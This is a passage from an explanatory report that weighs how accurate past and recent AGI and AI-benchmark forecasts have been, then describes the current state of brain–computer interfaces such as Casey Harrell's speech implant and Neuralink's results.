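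Jones and Bergen's result doesn't settle the bet, because the rules call for two-hour interviews by judges who are trying to identify the machine. Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, according to a copy of Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, saved in October 2025. In *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil is reported to have expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine genuinely passed.

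Kurzweil's book influenced Legg's date, so the two predictions are not independent. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that he had for ten years been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his distribution, and added that skeptics would deny that AGI had arrived when it did. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported Legg's 90% range as 2018 to 2036.

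Legg's date for AGI has held up better than some of his related predictions. He expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer on the standard ranking reached that speed until 2022. At the end of 2011 he also predicted that within eight years an impressive "proto-AGI" would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve simple new problems. No single system did all of this by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could chat, describe images and control a robot arm, but it could not process audio.

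Legg's current forecast also gives AGI a much higher chance of arriving soon than his old one implies. In 2011 he described his distribution as log-normal, a curve with a long tail on the late side. If that curve starts at the end of 2009, with a peak in 2025 and an average of 2028, AGI has about a 47% chance of arriving by now and a 54% chance by the end of 2027. If it has not arrived yet, as Legg maintains, its chance of arriving by the end of 2027 is (54 − 47) ÷ (100 − 47), or about 13%. Legg's estimate in November 2026 was 65%. His definition of Minimal AGI may be somewhat easier to meet than the one he had in mind in 2009, but most of the difference must come from what he has seen AI do since.

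If AGI arrives before 2030, Kurzweil and Legg will deserve a lot of credit, since few people expected it so soon at the time. But their success would be limited evidence that forecasting from computing power works, because Moravec and others used similar reasoning and reached different dates.

### Do past failures discredit current forecasts?

If AGI does not exist yet, every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and this would be true even if most forecasters were excellent. Their failure shows only that AGI has not arrived, not that today's predictions are probably wrong too. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AGI would arrive in 2035 may turn out to be right, but can't yet be counted as a success.

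Old long-range forecasts in general are also hard to learn much from, because many are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found. Minsky's "substantially solved" is an example.

A better version of the argument starts from history. Suppose you knew only that researchers had tried to build human-level AI for 70 years without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* years of failure as *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). For the next ten years, this is 10 / 81, or about 12%. Anyone who gives a much higher probability needs evidence from the technology itself.

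Those who expect AGI soon reply that this evidence now exists. Simon and Minsky had programs that each did one narrow thing, so they had to imagine a general one. Today a single model can write software, prove theorems and discuss law, and forecasters can measure how its abilities grow. The early programs also broke down as problems got larger, whereas the length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months.

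Past optimists could also point to new kinds of evidence. Researchers in the 1960s had programs that learned to play checkers, and those in the 1980s had expert systems that made money. The appeal to new evidence is stronger today because current models have overcome several of the problems that stopped earlier systems. They learn patterns that nobody can write down as rules, and they don't need a new program for each subject.

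They have also weakened Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind", which takes money and effort, and "insight", which takes a new idea. People can forecast grind reasonably well but are bad at forecasting insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported. If AI can turn computing power into new ideas, progress that once depended on insight may become easier to forecast. But AI may not be good at finding the ideas that AGI still needs.

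Early researchers wrongly thought that, because chess was so hard for people, a machine that mastered it must be close to general intelligence. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake with advanced mathematics, although current models are far more general than the chess computer Deep Blue. A forecaster who moves their AGI date earlier because of a famous proof should also look for similar progress in messier work.

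## How accurate have recent AI forecasts been?

Forecasts from the past ten years are easier to judge than Minsky's prediction that AI would be "substantially solved", because many give a probability, a deadline and a test that anyone can check. Most predict something narrower than AGI, such as an exam score or a company's revenue. Surveys and tournaments have usually underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, while several famous people have overestimated it.

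### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

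In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their scores are in the third column:

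| Forecaster | Probability | Score, since it happened | Score if it hadn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they think. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.21 (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09). If she rounds down to 0% to sound decisive, her expected score is worse, at 0.30.

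One bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is unreliable. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of fifty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen, and will score very badly on that one. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same development.

Forecasts given as ranges can reveal overconfidence before the answer is known. If people are 90% sure of each range they give, about nine in ten of the ranges should contain the answer. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked readers for such ranges on several questions, including how AI would rank against human entrants in a programming contest. Many of the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the answer was.

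AGI dates are much harder to score because AGI can arrive only once. One question from 2022 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he doesn't affirm it, the two groups' scores will be almost the same, at 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he does, both groups will score badly, at 0.98 and 0.83. The result also depends on Bostrom's judgement alone, and people already disagree about whether AGI exists. A forecaster who gives a median of 2060 but no probability of AGI by 2030 can't be scored in 2030.

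### The tournament of 2022

The Bostrom question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made individual forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The organizers offered prizes for good explanations. For questions about the distant future, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

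By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them measured AI progress, and the table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
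| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. The four errors were not independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all four results. Anyone who failed to foresee it would probably have been wrong on all of them.

The experts may have forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters because they expected faster progress and AI advanced quickly, rather than because they understood AI better. Different experts answered the tournament's climate questions, and they also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but climate technology advanced more slowly than either group predicted. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also predicted far too much capacity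 for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts' forecast was higher.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

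The participants' AGI forecasts were also inconsistent, so it is unclear which to score. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI differently, as AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the economy to the same extent, but that probably does not explain all of the difference. In the same survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072.

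### Forecasts of coding and mathematics

Forecasters kept underestimating AI's test scores after 2022. In late 2025, LEAP's panelists predicted the best score any model would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

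A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test contained only 15 hard problems. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, GPT-5.2 solved five, and 53% would be eight. When the panelists answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, but three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to that total, a smaller advance than the jump in the headline score implies. Even so, progress that the experts expected to take five years took a few weeks at most.

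A 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones was more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts in 2023 and judged the researchers "just right" overall. By then, AI could write high-school essays but still hadn't mastered laundry folding or the game Angry Birds.

That verdict came before AI's progress in mathematics. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The Millennium problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054, roughly thirty years away and slightly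 later than the 2023 forecast. Less than two years after that survey, in September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, and in November it helped prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

LEAP's experts came closer, though their score overstates their accuracy. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the event came about 14 years before the deadline. If the question had asked about 2026, the same experts would presumably have given a far lower probability and scored much worse. Todd gave a 7% chance for an earlier deadline, December 2027, which scores 0.86.

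Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Who has been most accurate?

Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts for the previous 18 months found that the public and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. Experts did better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that readers should have expected whatever company leaders promised in six months to take between six and 18 months.

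| Forecast | Made by | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | LEAP's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most LEAP panelists | 4% | 5.7% |
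| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. Of his five formal forecasts, three are still within the range he gave, and the other two were much too slow, meaning that progress was faster than he predicted. He might turn out to be too optimistic about revenue, which he predicted would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He also made less formal predictions in a March 2025 article that many readers accused of repeating company hype. About three of those are on track, and three or four were too slow.

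He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also thought of gains in test scores as points added, when he should have thought of them as multiples. By that measure, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. Five doublings take a score from 2% to 64%, while five gains of two points take it only to 12%. Scores flatten as they approach 100%, but a forecaster who adds points to a score near zero can be far too low for years.

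Todd has a stake in the result, because he has argued since early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. His comparison also covers a short period in which almost every measure moved in the same direction. In a slower period, the most cautious group would have looked most accurate.

A separate survey gives a useful check, because its 421 participants registered their forecasts for 2025 in advance. They were mostly junior people from the field who followed AI closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how their median forecasts compared with the results:

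| Measure | When they answered | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
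| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI test scores well, though they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Their task was somewhat easier because OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores around the time they were answering, including FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. They were less accurate about other outcomes. AI revenue was almost twice what they expected, while public concern about AI barely rose.

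The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

### How closely has reality followed AI 2027?

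AI 2027 gives specific numbers so that its scenario can be checked later. The AI 2027 team scores it by pace. If the scenario has a number doubling in 12 months and it takes 16, reality is moving at 75% of the scenario's speed. The team put the overall pace at about 65% for 2025. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70–90%.

These percentages combine very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion in the scenario.

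The figure for 2025 depends considerably on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. For the August grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so some of the apparent improvement since the first grading may come from leaving out the SWE-bench miss.

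The largest quantitative shortfalls were in public attention to AI and in how much AI speeds up research. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the 17% score for research speed-up mostly reflected a lower estimate of the initial speed-up, rather than slow growth since then. By November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, the authors put this speed-up about five months ahead of the scenario. This measure is not yet reliable, since it moved from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in three months.

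The scenario also included political and commercial events. It placed Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, close to one estimate of the actual gap, which is seven months. It also had China merging its AI companies into a single national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. The race between American companies has been closer than predicted, with the leader zero to two months ahead at the end of 2025 instead of three to nine.

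All these grades come from the people who wrote the scenario. They have published the spreadsheets behind them, so critics can choose different weights.

### The predictions that came too early

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only the image analysis part of the job. Even on that reading his career advice was wrong, because a doctor who ignored it in 2016 could have finished training years ago and found plenty of work.

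Elon Musk said in an interview in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years". No AI that most people would describe that way had arrived by the end of 2025 or by April 2026. A single miss is forgivable because he said "probably", but Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) notes that Musk has predicted AGI within a year for several years running. A forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving each year implies only about a 6% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) that it will fail to arrive three years in a row.

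Dario Amodei's prediction is harder to grade. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. If he meant all the code in the world, he was clearly wrong by September 2025. That October he said it was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. In March he had not specified whose code he meant, and few listeners would have guessed that he was talking mainly about his own company and its customers.

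AI Forecast Ledger counts all three of these predictions as missed, along with Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only one of its five settled forecasts that came true was the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. This record doesn't prove that AI is overhyped, because the site deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", and people rarely notice when a panel of experts underestimates AI progress.

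Skeptics also grade their own predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Many predictions of this kind are that something won't happen within a year. The tournament results show how well a forecaster can do by assuming that nothing will change, though that assumption would have failed badly on mathematics in 2026.

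Forecasts of the economy as a whole have been more accurate than more dramatic forecasts. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". These forecasts cover only the near term, and even people who expected very capable AI thought it would take time to spread.

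### When a prediction has no test

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ends with predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. It has graded 69 predictions since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

The report counts a prediction as a hit only if every part of it comes true. For example, it predicted that opposition to data centers would become a campaign issue in the United States and affect the 2026 elections. The first part came true, but the report scored the prediction as a partial hit because of the second. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses.

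Even a strict success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities. Getting half of your predictions right is excellent if each had a 10% chance and poor if each had a 90% chance. The Brier score avoids this problem because forecasters have to say how confident they are.

The last of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it, since the report doesn't define AGI, and contrasts it with LEAP's question, which specifies the level of skill and the cost that would count. By autumn 2027, a system could meet Shane Legg's standard for Minimal AGI but not LEAP's standard, and a grader could then correctly mark the prediction right or wrong, depending on the standard used. Another prediction on the list, that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations from customers' AI agents, can be graded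 just by checking state laws.

A forecast about AGI can be easy to grade if it is about what people will say. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected one or more AI companies to claim that they had created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. His forecast arguably came true when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, whether or not OpenAI had created AGI. No event could disprove another prediction in the collection, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's warning that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines.

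How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is graded. In spring 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found AI revenue well below the figure of about $100 billion a year in a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of roughly $45 billion at the time. By July, that had reached $100 billion.

### Do errors on benchmarks carry over to AGI dates?

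Forecasters in the 2022 tournament and LEAP underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes did too. If forecasters keep underestimating how fast AI improves on benchmarks, their dates for AGI may be too late for the same reason.

When AGI arrives depends on how much progress is still needed as well as on how fast AI improves. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI is 20 steps away and that AI takes one step a year, so AGI is 20 years off. If AI actually takes two steps a year, the wait is ten years. But if AGI is also 40 steps away, because tests leave out much of what people do at work, the original forecast of 20 years was right. Benchmark results can show that a forecaster misjudged the speed of progress, but they reveal very little about how much more is needed.

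Some people who expect AGI late, such as Ege Erdil in Epoch AI's example, accept that test scores will rise quickly but doubt that the tests measure what matters. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The 2022 tournament also found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. That result concerns catastrophes rather than AGI dates, but it is another reason not to assume that people who forecast benchmarks accurately are right about the distant future.

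Revenue is a better measure of AI's usefulness than test scores, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them. Forecasters underestimated 2025 revenue by almost half, and revenue had already passed superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026 by July of that year. This suggests that they misjudged AI's usefulness as well as its test scores. But this evidence is limited, because AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, and a few very profitable uses can bring in a lot of revenue while most jobs stay the same.

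A past error is also no reason to adjust a forecast that has already corrected it. Todd says he had fixed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since. By contrast, the 2054 date for a Millennium problem comes from the same survey as the researchers' dates for HLMI, and both reflect the same view of how fast AI was moving. The case for moving a date earlier is therefore strongest for surveys from 2024 and before. It does not support the very earliest dates, because AI 2027, one of the fastest forecasts of its time, was still somewhat too fast when its authors graded it in August 2026.

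## What can brain–computer interfaces do today?

Brain–computer interfaces (BCIs) let some paralyzed people write, talk through a computer and use the internet. The fastest implants produce words at a third to a half the speed of ordinary conversation, which is about 160 words per minute. Getting information into the brain is much harder. Almost all of these devices are experimental. Researchers build them to restore lost abilities, although some people hope later versions will join human minds to AI.

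The most detailed evidence comes from Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain in 2023, when he was 45. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute with it. Before he had the system, he managed 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to understand his speech.

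### How an implant turns attempted speech into words

ALS cuts the connection between brain and muscles, but the part of the brain that directs speech can keep working. Harrell's system turns its activity into words in six steps:

1. Harrell tries to say a sentence. Neurons in his speech motor cortex, which controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box, fire brief electrical pulses called spikes.
2. Four chips, each with 64 electrodes 1.5 millimeters long, pick up the voltage near those neurons. The system samples it 30,000 times a second.
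3. Software filters out interference. It counts a spike whenever the voltage dips 4.5 times as far as its typical fluctuation, and it also measures the overall strength of the signal.
4. The decoder, a neural network, converts the pattern across all 256 electrodes into a probability for each English speech sound. It does this every 80 milliseconds.
5. A language model finds the most likely series of words for those sounds, from a vocabulary of 125,000.
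6. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice based on recordings from before Harrell's illness can read them aloud.

To train the decoder, researchers show Harrell a sentence and record his brain activity while he tries to say it. On the first day, 30 minutes of this was enough for 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary, according to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a 2024 paper about him. After another 1.4 hours of training, the system reached 90.2% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and it later reached 97.5%. Two systems from 2023 needed about 17 hours of recordings.

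The language model matters because many sounds are easy to confuse. For example, the decoder might give "bills" a 55% chance and "pills" 45%, since the lips move the same way for both. If the sentence so far is "the nurse brought my", the language model might rate "pills" as 20 times more likely than "bills". Weighting the two words gives 0.55 for "bills" and 0.45 × 20 = 9 for "pills", so the system chooses "pills" with about 94% confidence. It will probably also choose "pills" when the speaker means "bills".

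These systems decode attempts to move, not thoughts in general. In 2025, a Stanford University team also decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, but with a 125,000-word vocabulary, about a quarter of the words were wrong even in the best result.

Harrell controls a cursor in much the same way. He imagines moving his hand, and a second decoder converts the brain activity into the cursor's direction and speed. A third decoder detects when he wants to click.

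### Where the electrodes go

Neurons produce tiny signals that fade quickly with distance. Electrodes therefore record more detail the closer they are to the neurons, but getting close requires riskier surgery.

| Position | What the electrodes record | Surgery and main risks | What users have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cortex | Spikes from individual neurons or a few neighbors | Surgeons open the skull and push electrodes into brain tissue, which can cause bleeding, infection or scarring | Speech, typing and precise cursor control |
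| On the brain's surface | Combined activity of many thousands of neurons | Surgeons open the skull but do not pierce the brain; bleeding and infection remain possible | Speech and simple commands |
| In a blood vessel | Similar combined activity, but weaker | Doctors thread the device through a vein in the neck, which can damage or block the vessel | Clicks and menu choices |
| Outside the skull | The blurred activity of very large groups of neurons | None | Slow spelling and simple commands |

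Surface electrodes can do better than this ranking suggests. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used them to decode a woman's attempted speech at 78 words per minute, faster than anyone had achieved by then with electrodes inside the cortex. Their signals can also be steady. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a man with ALS who operated a computer with six spoken commands for three months. The system recognized about 91% of his commands without recalibration, although distinguishing six commands is much easier than distinguishing 125,000 words.

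Synchron makes the best-known interface placed inside a blood vessel, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that resembles the stents doctors use to open arteries. In a US trial with six participants, it caused no deaths or lasting disability during the first year. It is unlikely to match Harrell's implant at decoding free speech because it has so few electrodes, all outside the brain tissue.

Reading brain activity from outside the skull is harder, because bone and skin smear the signals together. In 2025, researchers at Meta tried to work out what healthy volunteers were typing using only their brain activity. With electrodes on the scalp, they got 67% of the characters wrong. A scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields cut this to 32%, but such scanners are large and need a shielded room, so people can't wear them in daily life.

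The surgical risks of electrodes inside the cortex look moderate so far. The first 14 people in the BrainGate trials, the long-running US research program that Harrell later joined, had six serious device-related problems over a combined 33 years. None had a brain infection, and the device caused no deaths or permanent disability. Someone who can't speak might reasonably accept that risk, but 14 people are too few to reveal rare complications, which would matter a great deal if healthy people had the operation.

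### How well speech implants work

The word error rate is the share of words that a system gets wrong. The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for a ten-word sentence if errors were spread evenly. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so more sentences come out perfect than an even spread would produce.

| Reported | Participant | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate | Chance that ten words are all right |
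|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A man paralyzed by a stroke | 50 | 15 | 26% | 5% |
| 2023 | A woman with ALS (Stanford) | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% | 7% |
| 2023 | A woman paralyzed by a stroke (San Francisco) | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% | 5% |
| 2024 | Harrell | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% | 78% |
| June 2026 | Harrell, trying to speak aloud | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% | Over 90% |
| June 2026 | Harrell, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% | 70% |
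| October 2026 | One Neuralink participant | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% | 55% |

Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024) notes that the 2023 systems were of limited use because they got one word in four wrong. The drop in errors since then has mattered more than the gain in speed. A person who produces 78 words per minute but has to repeat most sentences may communicate more slowly than one who produces 32 and is understood the first time.

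Harrell's results also show a trade-off between speed and accuracy. He switched from trying to speak aloud to mouthing words silently because it tired him less. His speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50, but the decoder made more mistakes. Card and colleagues suggest that the two ways of speaking may produce different brain activity.

Most of these error rates come from tests in which people repeat sentences from a screen, which is easier than ordinary conversation. Of the 183,060 sentences Harrell produced in his own time, the system got 53% exactly right, and he corrected another 13%. He rated 26% as mostly correct and the remaining 8% or so as wrong. The sentences averaged almost 11 words, so if errors were spread evenly, getting 53% of sentences exactly right would mean getting about 6% of words wrong. This rough estimate is several times his error rate in the best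 tests. However, Harrell marked strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, and he often ran several sentences together, which gave each recorded sentence more chances to contain an error.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, announced its speech result on October 28, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), one participant reached 75 words per minute with a 5.8% error rate in the first week of use. The lead investigator, Nader Pouratian, presented the data at an ALS conference, but Neuralink had not published a full paper.

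This is an impressive start, since Harrell's system still got about one word in ten wrong on its second day of use, at a lower speed. But Neuralink has not described the test, so it is unclear whether the participant was copying sentences or speaking freely, or whether 75 words per minute was an average or a peak. If the participant was copying sentences, the fair comparison is with Harrell's 3.5% error rate at 50 words per minute, and the higher speed could explain Neuralink's extra errors. If the participant was speaking freely, Neuralink's system would be much faster than Harrell's, with accuracy close to the rough estimate for Harrell's.

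A third team has reported less so far. In June, surgeons at the University of Michigan performed the first operation in a trial of the Connexus implant, according to its maker, Paradromics (2026). The company announced that by September the participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. She chose her own words, which is a better test than copying sentences. Like Neuralink's device, Connexus is fully implanted, so no wires pass through the skin.

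Nearly all of this work is in English. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, from November 2025, reports a system for Mandarin, in which tone can change a syllable's meaning. The system used surface electrodes to distinguish 394 syllables with their tones, and it got 73% of characters right in test sentences, at about 50 characters per minute. For that test, the researchers used a microphone to detect when the participant started to speak, which would not work for someone who can't make a sound.

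Most of these systems wait for a complete word or sentence before producing speech, which makes it hard for users to interrupt someone or sound sarcastic. In 2025 the researchers working with Harrell converted his brain activity directly into sound with almost no delay. He could change his intonation and sing simple melodies, but listeners understood only a little over half of the words.

### Typing and using a computer

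Many people with spinal cord injuries can talk but can't use their hands, so a speech implant would not help them much. Typing implants have improved steadily. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria*, a review of devices for people who can't speak, describes an early surface implant with which a woman with late-stage ALS spelled about two letters a minute. Later, people with electrodes inside the cortex selected 27 correct characters a minute by moving a cursor, and then wrote about 90 a minute by imagining handwriting. (The review gives the last figure as 90 words, but the experiment measured characters.)

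*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) reports a faster method, in which participants try to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. The best speed was 110 characters a minute, or 22 words, with 1.6% of words wrong. The decoder needed as few as 30 practice sentences. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one participant had ALS and the other a spinal cord injury, so the method is not limited to one cause of paralysis.

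Harrell used his cursor for about two hours a day, to browse the web, join video calls and paste in text that the speech decoder had produced. The researchers compared it with an eye tracker, a camera below the screen that requires no surgery. On a grid of small squares, he transmitted information more than three times as fast with the implant. The eye tracker was about 50% faster on a grid of large squares, and Harrell kept using his eyes to select the big buttons in the system's own menus.

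### Where AI already comes in

Both the decoder and the language model are forms of AI, and better AI explains a lot of the recent progress. Harrell has had the same electrodes since 2023. Late in the study, Card and colleagues replaced his speech decoder with a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and word accuracy in copying tests reached 99.2%. The new decoder also needed less tuning from Harrell. He could read up to 20 sentences at the start of each day to tune it, or none at all, and the system kept adjusting itself in the background.

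In the Mandarin study, adding a language model raised the share of characters the system got right from 61.5% to 73.1%. It also raised the system's speed from 50 characters a minute to about 57.

A language model can make mistakes harder to notice, because it produces plausible phrases even when the decoder has made an error. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, but a listener can't tell which part is wrong. Harrell can see the text and correct it, but someone too tired to do so has to leave the mistake in.

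AI can also suggest what to say. In 2024 Synchron added ChatGPT to its software, which offers several replies to a message and lets the user pick one with a click. This is a big help to someone who can only click, but the words are partly the model's, and a tired user may accept a reply that isn't quite what they meant.

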